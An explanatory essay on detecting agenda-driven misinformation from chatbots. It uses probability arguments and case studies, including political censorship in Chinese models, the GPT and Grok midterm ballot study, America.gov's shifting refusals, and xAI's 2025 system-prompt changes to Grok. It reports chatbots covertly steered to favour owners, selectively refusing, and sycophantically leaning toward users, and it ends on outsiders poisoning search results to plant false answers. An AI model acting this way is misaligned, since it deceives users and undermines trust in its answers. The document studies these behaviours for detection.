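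Feeling steered would be stronger evidence of steering if people seldom felt it with a chatbot that promoted nothing. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, for instance, the feeling would raise the probability of steering from 2% to about 8%. The feeling is probably weaker evidence in politics. If a user sees bias in 40% of the neutral answers on a subject they care about, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2.5, even if that user never misses real steering.

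Not feeling steered is even weaker evidence than feeling steered, and it gives a user almost no evidence that a chatbot is honest. Of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade, 77.7% noticed nothing, compared with 89.3% of those who saw neutral descriptions. Noticing nothing therefore lowers a 2% suspicion only to about 1.7%, or to 1.9% if the chatbot conceals its intent.

Reports from many users can be more useful than any one person's feeling. With about 400 people in each group, Salvi and colleagues could easily distinguish the persuasive chatbot from the neutral one by the share of people who reported bias, but they could not do so reliably when the chatbot concealed its intent. Outside an experiment, a rumour or a viral screenshot could make many users suspicious at once, and their reports would then be little better evidence than a single report.

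A user's suspicion about a particular product deserves more weight once they know that the chatbot promotes something. In the bookshop, a randomly chosen book had a 20% chance of being sponsored. When people noticed bias in the persuasive chatbot, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which is 16 times the odds for a random book. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the figure was 68%, or more than eight times the odds. So if a company admits that its shopping assistant accepts sponsors, a user's suspicion that it is pushing a particular heater is worth taking seriously. The user can then reread the answer and check whether that heater got three enthusiastic paragraphs while its rivals got one neutral line each.

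## Which patterns in the answers point to an agenda?

Someone who compares how much praise a chatbot gives its owner's heater and its rivals' heaters is looking for a pattern. Patterns are usually better evidence than single answers, because honest error, inherited skew and steering tend to produce different ones. For a heater company's chatbot, they might look like this:

| Pattern | Honest error | Inherited skew | Steering |
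|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in one direction | About half help the company | Most help the company if the training text flattered it | Most help the company |
| Errors on topics where someone has a stake | Errors follow difficulty, whoever benefits | Errors follow gaps in the training text | Errors cluster where a falsehood pays, even on easy questions |
| Selective refusal | A filter blocks "fire" for every brand | The chatbot avoids subjects that its raters found touchy | The chatbot discusses rivals' recalls but not the company's |
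| Mirrored questions, with only the brand changed | Differences are small or random | The brand with the better press does better | The company's brand does better |
| Differences between languages | Answers are worst where sources are scarce | Answers follow what people write in each language | Answers change with the market the company wants to influence |
| Departure from other chatbots | Departures have no consistent direction | Chatbots with similar training text share the slant | Only the company's own chatbot departs |

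Inherited skew and steering look alike in several rows, so ruling out honest error is the easy part.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose a user checks the chatbot's answers about the company and finds 12 errors, 11 of which make the company look better than it should. If honest errors are as likely to hurt the company as to help it, they behave like coin tosses. There are 12 ways to get exactly one unfavourable error and one way to get none, so the chance of 11 or more favourable errors is

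$$\frac{12+1}{2^{12}}=\frac{13}{4096}\approx 0.3\%$$

This is the chance that honest errors would look so one-sided, not the chance that the chatbot is honest. To estimate the second, the user also needs to know how often a steered chatbot would produce the same result. If 90% of a steered chatbot's errors favour its owner, the likelihood ratio for 11 out of 12 is

$$\frac{12\times 0.9^{11}\times 0.1}{12\times 0.5^{12}}\approx 129$$

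With only these two possibilities, Bayes' rule would raise a 2% suspicion of steering to about 72%. The likelihood ratio falls quickly as the errors become more balanced, to 14 if ten of the 12 errors are favourable, 1.6 if nine are and 0.18 if eight are. Eight out of 12 is therefore evidence against steering this heavy, even though it looks lopsided. Lighter steering is hard to detect with so few errors. If only 70% of a steered chatbot's errors favoured its owner, eight out of 12 would give a ratio of about 1.9.

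The calculation also depends on where the errors came from and how the user found them. A user who checks only the flattering claims will find only flattering errors. Twelve errors that come from one outdated product page should count as closer to one error than to twelve. A user who notices a pattern and then looks for someone who benefits is also more likely to find a match by chance. With ten unrelated possible beneficiaries, the chance that honest errors would favour at least one of them this strongly rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

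Even a perfect count of errors can't rule out inherited skew. Suppose that of 1,000 chatbots, 20 are steered, 98 have an inherited skew, and 882 make random errors. In both the steered and the skewed chatbots, 90% of errors favour the owner. If 11 of a chatbot's 12 errors favour the owner, the probability of random error is only about 5%, but the probability of skew is 78% and that of steering 16%. Skew remains about five times as likely as steering because both produce favourable errors at the same rate.

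To help distinguish steering from skew, the user could ask equally difficult questions about rival heaters. If the chatbot learned from text in which positive reviews outnumber recall notices for every brand, its errors should flatter the rivals too. Suppose 90% of a skewed chatbot's errors about rivals flatter them, compared with half of a steered chatbot's. If six out of 12 such errors flattered the rivals, the result would favour steering over skew by about 460 to 1, while 11 out of 12 would favour skew by 129 to 1.

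This control fails if the training text was favorable only to the owner, perhaps because it included the company's brochures. The user can then ask another company's chatbot about the same heater. If it makes the same mistakes, they probably come from public text that both chatbots learned from or found on the web.

### Topics where someone has a stake

Steering should also make mistakes more common on topics where the owner has a stake. If the chatbot got eight of 40 questions about its owner wrong and two of 40 about rivals, its error rate would be four times as high on the questions about its owner. But if ten errors fell at random among the 80 questions, at least eight would be in the owner's set about 4% of the time. The questions about the owner might also be harder.

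Pan and Xu (2026) made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to each model in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%.

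The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example, that Gao Yu is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22%, compared with between 6% and 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range.

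Ignorance seems to explain some of these failures better than others. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law, which resembles an official statement. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That could be an ordinary hallucination by a model whose training data didn't mention Liu, although censorship may be the reason it didn't.

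The two groups differed more in how often they refused to answer than in how often they gave false answers. DeepSeek refused at least 13 times as often as any American model, but it was only two to four times as likely to give a completely inaccurate answer. A user who looked only for falsehoods would have missed the stronger evidence.

Pan and Xu then considered innocent explanations for the refusals, such as Chinese developers having weaker technology, different customers or different training text. If those factors were responsible, the Chinese models should also have refused many questions on less sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu chose 30 such questions on which the censored Chinese search engine Baidu returned information, and the gap in refusals between the two groups of models was much smaller. The version of ChatGLM they tested may have refused so few questions because it predated China's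 2023 rules on AI content, though its academic origins could also explain this.

This makes deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu stress that they did not prove it. The models were not randomly assigned to countries, most dated from 2023, and the sensitive questions may differ from the control questions in other ways. Decades of censorship have also left gaps in Chinese text, and those gaps would be largest on the subjects the government cares about. A developer could pass on these gaps, which stem from the state's aim, without adding any restrictions of its own.

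A deliberate policy can also cause refusals that serve nobody. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Some refusals have nothing to do with policy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about other political figures. But some of the responses it counted as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

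### Mirrored questions

A better control is to change one name in a question and keep everything else the same. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third the made-up cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Only the cities and the word for the government changed.

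Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They treated the foreign and invented settings about equally, so they weren't simply reacting to place names or to politics in general. General caution can't explain this result, and neither can task difficulty, because a petition is no harder to write for Beijing than for Atlanta.

The researchers also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. Organising mattered more, and the Chinese models refused to help with rallies and similar activities more often than with opinions, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research had found the same priority among China's human censors, who tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. A model that had only learned to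 avoid criticism would be unlikely to refuse to help with a peaceful pro-government campaign. The match with the censors' priorities is therefore better evidence of an agenda than a high refusal rate.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the word "Beijing" changes the answer, but not whether anyone intended this. The pattern could have come from training text, human feedback, explicit safety rules or a mixture, and the researchers still can't say which.

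Heater buyers can copy the method by asking for "the three main drawbacks" of the company's heater and then of a rival's. An unequal answer may be fair, because one heater may be worse. Buyers can also ask about an invented brand with the same specifications as the company's heater, much as Liu and colleagues used Kingsport. If the chatbot lists burns and high running costs for the invented brand but only "limited colour options" for the company's heater, the difference can't be due to the heaters themselves.

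### Differences between languages

If a company's chatbot confirms a product recall in German but denies it in English, the company may be protecting its English-speaking market, or the only recall notice on the web may be in German.

A difference in refusal rates between languages can be misleading evidence of an agenda. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, as expected if Russian restrictions had shaped them. But the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, as did the French model Mistral. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, although their American makers have no obvious reason to keep information from Chinese speakers. Most of these differences probably come from uneven training.

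A small difference can be informative too. Pan and Xu expected that if Chinese training text caused the refusals, models would refuse more in Chinese than in English. All of them did, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Asking in English didn't remove most of the restriction. This suggests that training text isn't the whole explanation, but the test isn't decisive, because what a model learns from Chinese text may also affect its English answers.

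Counting only refusals can hide a change in how a chatbot avoids a question. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models shifted from refusing outright to deflecting. A user comparing refusal rates might conclude that the models were more open in Chinese, although they were still avoiding the requests, only more politely.

### Departure from other models

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and measured how favourable each description was. The results varied with where the model came from (Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia or the West) and with which of the six official languages of the United Nations was used. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed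 from those aimed at domestic ones.

The paper's title fits these results, but a model can reflect its creators' ideology without anyone trying to spread it, because developers choose texts and raters from the world they know. Comparing models can show that one is unusual, but the user then has to ask whether anyone benefits from the difference.

The choice of models can also determine the result. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models to see whether the Chinese ones were especially likely to refuse political requests. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least that large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points. Their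 test with mirrored requests doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each model with itself.

Agreement between models can be just as misleading. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of invented voters and asked which of eleven parties each voter should choose in Japan's February 2026 election. According to Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views because of the sources the models could access. The three companies are unlikely to share a wish to help that party. A user who saw only one of the models do this might have suspected an agenda, but comparing it with the other four would have removed most of that suspicion.

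A political lean shared by many models may also depend on the kind of question. In *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 abstract policy questions and found the left-of-centre lean reported in earlier studies. The results were very different when nine leading models considered 48 real Swiss referendums. A company pursuing a political aim would presumably care more about real votes than about questionnaires, so this result fits inherited skew better than deliberate steering.

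### An ambiguous case: the 2026 ballot study

In October 2026 Convovo, a research team working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers used the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which developers build models into their own products. They named only the race, let the model search the web, and demanded one candidate without hedging. They asked about each of 479 races three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the main figures from Convovo's public data:

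| Model | Answers | Refused | Chose a Democrat | Chose a Republican | Chose someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,437 | 313 | 1,082 | 29 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,437 | 375 | 86 | 952 | 24 |

When the models chose a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages leave out refusals and other candidates, so the IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates how often Grok picked Republicans. Across all answers, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time.

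Results this one-sided can't be random error, but they exaggerate how strongly the models lean. A model that finds one party's candidates a little better will nearly always choose that party if it has to name a single winner, just as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every time.

The two models' answers mirrored each other less when Convovo turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in an earlier run of 30 races without search, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races.

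Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in the model itself, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. That is plausible, but the models also received the names when search was turned off. Antipov (2026) adds in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that the sample of 30 races is too small to establish the causes.

Grok and GPT ran very different searches. Grok cited posts on X, Musk's social network, in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It often looked up immigration, taxes and crime. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, looked up health care and abortion more often, and sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok compared both candidates more often, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican had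 a major controversy.

An owner with a political aim could have arranged these habits, and Musk has spent heavily on Republican candidates, but there are also commercial explanations. Common ownership is an obvious reason for Grok to search X, and IBTimes UK notes that GPT relied on outlets with OpenAI content partnerships. A model that searches for "crime" will also find different pages from one that searches for "abortion", even if nobody chose the search terms for political reasons.

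Most suspiciously, each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) that Convovo hadn't written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh thinks they may be hidden instructions. If they were simply instructions to favour Republicans, Grok should probably have done so without search too, but without search it almost always refused. Instructions about which sources to trust would fit this pattern better, as would ordinary instructions for using the search tool combined with skewed search results. Hidden text is weak evidence of steering because operators routinely add it, but reading it could settle much of the question.

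OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect how people use ChatGPT and said ChatGPT is objective by default in political conversations. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused Convovo's question, although Parikh says simple prompts led them to give similar recommendations. Other research partly supports OpenAI. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Chatbots also mostly avoided recommending a party before Spain's general election, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

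The American users did get slightly slanted answers. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the user's own party, mainly in what they emphasised. A company trying to elect Democrats wouldn't want its chatbot to lean Republican for Republicans, so the pattern looks more like sycophancy than an agenda. A user who suspects a political slant can turn off memory and ask again before blaming the chatbot's owner.

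Convovo's results are strong evidence that the two models favour different parties when a developer forces them to choose, but much weaker evidence that either company wanted this. Giving each model the other's search results would be a useful next experiment. If Grok then chose Democrats, the slant would come mostly from its searches, and investigators could concentrate on who or what determined those searches.

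### When a model contradicts itself

All of these patterns leave some doubt about whether the model had the right answer. The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues reduces that doubt by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. A contradiction between the two is harder to excuse as a mistake than a falsehood alone, because ignorance can't explain why the model departed from its own neutral answer.

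Suppose the heater company's chatbot correctly describes the recall when a user asks for a history of heater safety, but denies it when the user asks whether to buy the heater. If the company steers only the sales conversations, the chatbot might deny the recall there half the time. An unsteered chatbot that had already given the right answer might deny it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 50, which raises a 2% suspicion to about 50%. The simple false denial earlier had a ratio of 10 and raised the same suspicion to 17%.

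The 1% is a guess, and chatbots can be inconsistent without having an agenda. A web search may find the recall notice once and miss it the next time. Repeating both questions in fresh conversations helps show whether chance explains the difference. If the chatbot mentions the recall in all five neutral conversations and in none of five sales conversations, chance is a poor explanation. That split would have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 if the wording made no difference, however often the chatbot tends to mention the recall.

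The wording could still affect the answer for an innocent reason, such as a habit of keeping shopping advice cheerful. Asking about a rival's recalled heater in the same two ways would test this. If the chatbot also omits the rival's recall when the conversation turns to shopping, it probably tends to please shoppers in general. The user should also avoid leading questions, which encourage sycophantic answers.

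Liu and colleagues used a similar idea to test whether Chinese models refused requests for harmless political criticism because they mistook them for attempts to organise people. They asked the models to classify the same requests instead of helping with them. The models could tell criticism from organising but still refused some of the requests for criticism, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the refusals.

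A contradiction should raise a user's suspicion more than consistent answers should lower it. If the company's instructions made the chatbot deny the recall in every conversation, the user would find a contradiction only by asking the same model the neutral question through a different company's product, where those instructions didn't apply.

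## What do sudden changes in the answers reveal?

A chatbot can also contradict its own earlier answers. Suppose the heater company's chatbot correctly reports the recall throughout March but denies it from 1 April. A user who saw only the April answers couldn't tell whether the system had ever found the recall notice. The March answers show that it had. They are also a better comparison than the answers of a rival's chatbot, which may have learned from different text.

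Inherited skew rarely changes this fast. It lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay the same until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Retraining usually alters answers on many subjects at once, whereas an operator can take a minute to add a line to the system prompt and change the answers on one subject from the next conversation on. But answers can change just as quickly if the operator switches to a newer model with a different skew, or if the regulator moves the recall notice to an address that the chatbot's search doesn't reach. A sudden change is good evidence that someone altered something, but the user still has to work out who did it and why.

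### Checking a second topic

The company might have stopped its chatbot from discussing any brand's recalls, perhaps because its lawyers were worried about mistakes. To distinguish this from protecting its own heater, the user has to compare two changes. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the share of answers that mention the company's recall before and after the change, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the same shares for a rival's recall. Then

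$$D = (a_2 - a_1) - (b_2 - b_1)$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. If mentions of the company's recall fall from 90% to 10% while mentions of the rival's fall from 85% to 80%, *D* is −75 percentage points, and almost all of the change is specific to the company. If mentions of the rival's recall also fall to 15%, *D* is −10 points, which suggests that the system is mentioning recalls less often in general.

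The method assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount if nobody had singled out the company, so the two recalls should be about equally old and well known. A *D* near zero doesn't completely clear the company, because a rule against discussing any recalls mostly protects it if its heaters have had six recalls and its rivals' have had one. The method also requires answers from before the change, and few people save any, so users often have to depend on journalists who tested the chatbot when it launched.

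### How much answers drift anyway

Some change is normal. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The researchers, from Stanford and MIT, separated questions that news could affect from questions whose answers should stay the same, such as how a candidate had voted before 2024. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of that model's answers to the same question:

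$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{u}}\rVert}$$

Here **u** is one day's embedding and **ū** is the average. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.

The distances jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last jump had a known cause, a new version of GPT-4o. The jump on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it was prominent in predictions about the election but not in explanations of how elections work. These models had no internet access, so the news didn't cause the jump.

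The changes that Cen and colleagues found in the text were slight, although a reader could suspect an agenda because rival companies' models changed on the same day, two months before an election, and mainly on the more sensitive questions. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict how men and women would vote by saying that it wasn't possible. Afterwards it apologised before declining. The researchers had requested a fixed version of that model, so a model's answers can change without an announced update. They couldn't identify the cause, but something that affected both companies' models, perhaps in the way the researchers collected the answers, is more likely than coordination between competitors.

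The answers also varied from day to day, although the researchers had turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. When they asked Gemini about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's campaign, one answer focused on his approval ratings and the investigation of his son Hunter. A later one began with classified documents, his age and the economy. A user who saw only those two answers might have suspected Google of protecting Biden's son.

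This baseline probably understates how often chatbots change, because Cen and colleagues tested models through APIs, and chatbot operators also adjust their prompts and filters. The study used embeddings, which measure how similar two answers are but not whether either is true, so it doesn't show how often honest systems reverse a factual claim. It does show that a change of tone or emphasis is very weak evidence of motivated misinformation.

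Anyone who watches a chatbot for long enough will also see changes that happen by chance. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question at random 20% of the time, and a user asks it once a day. The probability of refusals on three particular days in a row is 0.8%, but the probability of at least one such run in 100 days is about 47%. The user avoids this problem if an outside event determines which days to check. Suppose a newspaper quotes the chatbot's account of the recall, and the chatbot refuses to discuss it on each of the next three days. If a company that steers its chatbot would react that quickly a fifth of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.008, or 25. That would raise the probability that the company is steering the chatbot from 2% to about 34%.

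### Suspicious and innocent changes

The timing of a change in a chatbot's answers is most incriminating when the original answer was true but embarrassing to the company. If the chatbot described a recall accurately and stopped doing so once a newspaper noticed, the company had no mistake to correct. If the chatbot had instead denied a real recall, the company ought to fix the answer within hours of finding out, and a quick change is to its credit.

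A narrow change is more suspicious than a broad one because new models and broken searches seldom affect just one awkward subject. A change that favours the owner is also more suspicious, since accidental changes wouldn't tend to do so. A company's silence about the cause is weaker evidence. An honest company can usually say what it changed, but many companies never explain their updates, so silence means little unless the company normally explains them.

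A change is less suspicious if the company announced it before anyone complained, if it affects answers about rivals and neutral subjects just as much, or if some of the new answers make the company look worse. New facts can also explain a change. If the regulator withdrew the recall on 31 March, the April answers should differ.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using information from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok power it, as Stan reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026).

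Some of the first answers from the US government's new AI chatbot contradicted President Trump, who falsely claims to have won the 2020 election. When asked about voter fraud in that election, the chatbot replied that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Democratic politicians soon began sharing its answers.

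ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that America.gov started declining "political questions" about the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions while he was still speaking at the launch. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that on Tuesday morning the chatbot said grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contradicting Trump's claim that they had. It refused the question that afternoon but was answering such questions again by evening.

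*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers were inconsistent on Wednesday. When Lotz asked at about 9:15 a.m. who had won in 2020, it replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also declined to say where Barack Obama was born. An editor in New Jersey got refusals too, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, the response depended on how the user worded the question. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was giving her much the same answers as at launch.

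Reports also conflict about inflation. The Straits Times found that on Wednesday the chatbot declined to answer the question about election fraud but still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked a slightly different question, whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The chatbot called this untrue on Tuesday but said on Wednesday that it couldn't answer. The headline of Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) goes further than Dale, who wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot.

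Some of this has innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question might be so close to the model's threshold for being too political that whether it gets an answer is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. And the site may store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours.

Caching can make a chance response look like policy. If the model happens to refuse a question and the site stores that refusal, several users may get the same response within two hours, so their reports should count as one. But if someone had made a single change during Tuesday's launch, caching couldn't explain why the answers were still mixed on Wednesday morning, because any answers stored before the change would have expired long before then.

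On Tuesday, the chatbot answered several sensitive questions and then began refusing them. Chance alone doesn't explain this well either. Most likely, someone tightened a rule against political answers, perhaps more than once. Such a rule could be a reasonable attempt to narrow the site's scope, since a service for people who need passports or Medicare doesn't have to discuss impeachments. A cautious operator might well not notice the chatbot's political answers until reporters started testing it.

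Some of the refusals don't fit that explanation well. The chatbot told Lotz that it answered questions about official information, but election results and grocery prices are official information. Dale noted that the accurate answers that disappeared had relied on federal sources. The change also came just after those answers had embarrassed the president, and it kept the chatbot from contradicting him further. But an operator determined to protect Trump would presumably have blocked the inflation answers everywhere and not let the election answers return within a day.

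On launch day, after Dale asked about the contradictions, the White House said that the site would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). It later told Lotz that updates would provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information". An administration would probably say this whether it was silencing the chatbot or repairing it, so these statements barely help to distinguish the two. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

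A control question would be more useful. If the chatbot refused to discuss Trump's impeachments but described Bill Clinton's, a general rule against political questions couldn't explain the difference. It would also help to know whether the chatbot confirmed official statistics that Trump likes to quote but refused to confirm those that contradict him. Without such a comparison, the episode is strong evidence that someone deliberately changed the chatbot, but only moderate evidence that they meant to protect the president.

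Even if someone intended to protect him, the refusals were not false statements. A person who asks who won in 2020 and gets no answer hasn't been told anything false and can look it up elsewhere. Saying that Trump had won would be worse. But a refusal can mislead if it comes with a false reason. Someone who reads that the site answers questions about "official information" and then gets no election result might conclude that no official result exists.

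### Grok in 2025

Grok changed suddenly several times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, which clearly benefited both men. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the line without approval, thinking it would help. He said the company removed it once users pointed it out. His reply confirmed what users had seen in Grok's account of its instructions, but outsiders had only the company's word for who wrote the line and why.

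On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, require a review of changes and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

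The change favoured one of Musk's causes. He was born in South Africa and had often accused its politicians of encouraging violence against white people. But the chatbot described the claim as disputed in many of its replies, and an answer about genocide under a picture of a dog was bound to attract attention. This makes a carefully planned campaign unlikely, but it isn't evidence against a hasty attempt to steer the chatbot.

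That summer Musk also announced changes. The Daily Beast reported that he was unhappy with two of Grok's answers, one naming misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization and another stating that right-wing violence had become more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. He called the second a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that he promised to fix the first answer, and that a day later Grok gave low birth rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's, as the greatest threat. This is much better evidence of steering than an unexplained change, because Grok's owner said in advance which answer he wanted changed.

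In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days the chatbot was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, apologised and said that for 16 hours a faulty update had made Grok prone to echoing extremist posts by X users. Outsiders could confirm from the company's published prompts that it had added and then removed the instruction, but they could not confirm its account of the faulty update.

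The July posts don't seem to have helped anyone. A planned partnership between xAI and the GSA collapsed then, according to internal emails that WIRED reported and GovExec (2026) cites. The antisemitic posts were probably an accident, but xAI chose to favor politically incorrect answers.

The Times also tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

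Those counts alone are weak evidence of steering. At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If 35 answers had each moved left or right at random, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time. Musk's public complaints are a stronger reason to suspect the rightward shift than the counts are. The leftward shifts suggest that xAI had limited control over the result, whatever it was trying to do.

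In November, days after xAI released Grok 4.1, the chatbot began praising Musk extravagantly. It ranked him among the greatest minds in history and called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok into saying it. Some users were trying to get absurd answers, but others had asked for straightforward comparisons. TechCrunch reported that Grok chose Musk over almost everyone, though not over the baseball player Shohei Ohtani. Users could test Musk's explanation by putting another billionaire's name in the same prompts and seeing whether Grok praised that person as much.

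### What "unauthorized" can excuse

xAI used the explanation of an unapproved change in February and again in May. It may well have been true both times. Employees do make changes without permission, and xAI reversed both of these quickly, which a company that wanted to keep the new answers would have had less reason to do. The May statement also gave a precise time that outsiders could compare with Grok's first strange replies, although this would only confirm when the change happened.

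An unauthorized instruction can still steer users. An employee who tells a chatbot to ignore criticism of the boss is trying to influence what users believe. If xAI's account is right, the aim behind the February answers was the employee's, not the company's. That affects who is to blame, but it doesn't make the answers more trustworthy.

Blaming an unauthorized change also becomes less convincing each time a company does it. After the first incident, users have little reason to expect another. Once the company has promised reviews and monitoring, a further change would mean either that those safeguards had failed or that the company wanted the change. xAI did not describe the July instruction or the November praise as unauthorized, so the safeguards it promised in May may have worked. If they did, the company was responsible for Grok's instructions in both months.

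The direction of the changes is better evidence of an agenda than their repetition. Repetition alone can't distinguish a company with an agenda from a careless one, because a careless company will also have repeated accidents. In three of the four episodes (February, May and November), Grok favoured Musk or one of his causes. If a careless change had a one in ten chance of doing that, at least three out of four would do so only about 0.4% of the time.

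That figure probably exaggerates the case against xAI. Journalists and users look especially hard for failures that involve Musk, so the best-known episodes are not a fair sample of Grok's failures. If half of the accidents that become famous favour the owner, the probability that at least three out of four do so rises to 31%. A complete log of changes to Grok's instructions, including those nobody noticed, would show which figure is closer to the truth.

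## Could someone other than the maker be behind a false answer?

People outside the company can also influence a chatbot's answers, and even a complete log of its instructions would not show this. Suppose a dealer with a warehouse full of the recalled heaters publishes 50 web pages, disguised as reviews and local news, claiming there was never a recall. The heater company's chatbot searches the web, finds those pages and tells a user that the heaters were never recalled. The answer is motivated misinformation because it serves the dealer's aim. It also helps the company, though nobody there chose it.

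### How an outsider gets in

The quickest way for an outsider to cause a false answer is through search. A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into search queries, reads some of the results and summarises them. Anyone who gets a page near the top of those results can give the model a claim to read without having access to the model, even if no person ever visits the page.

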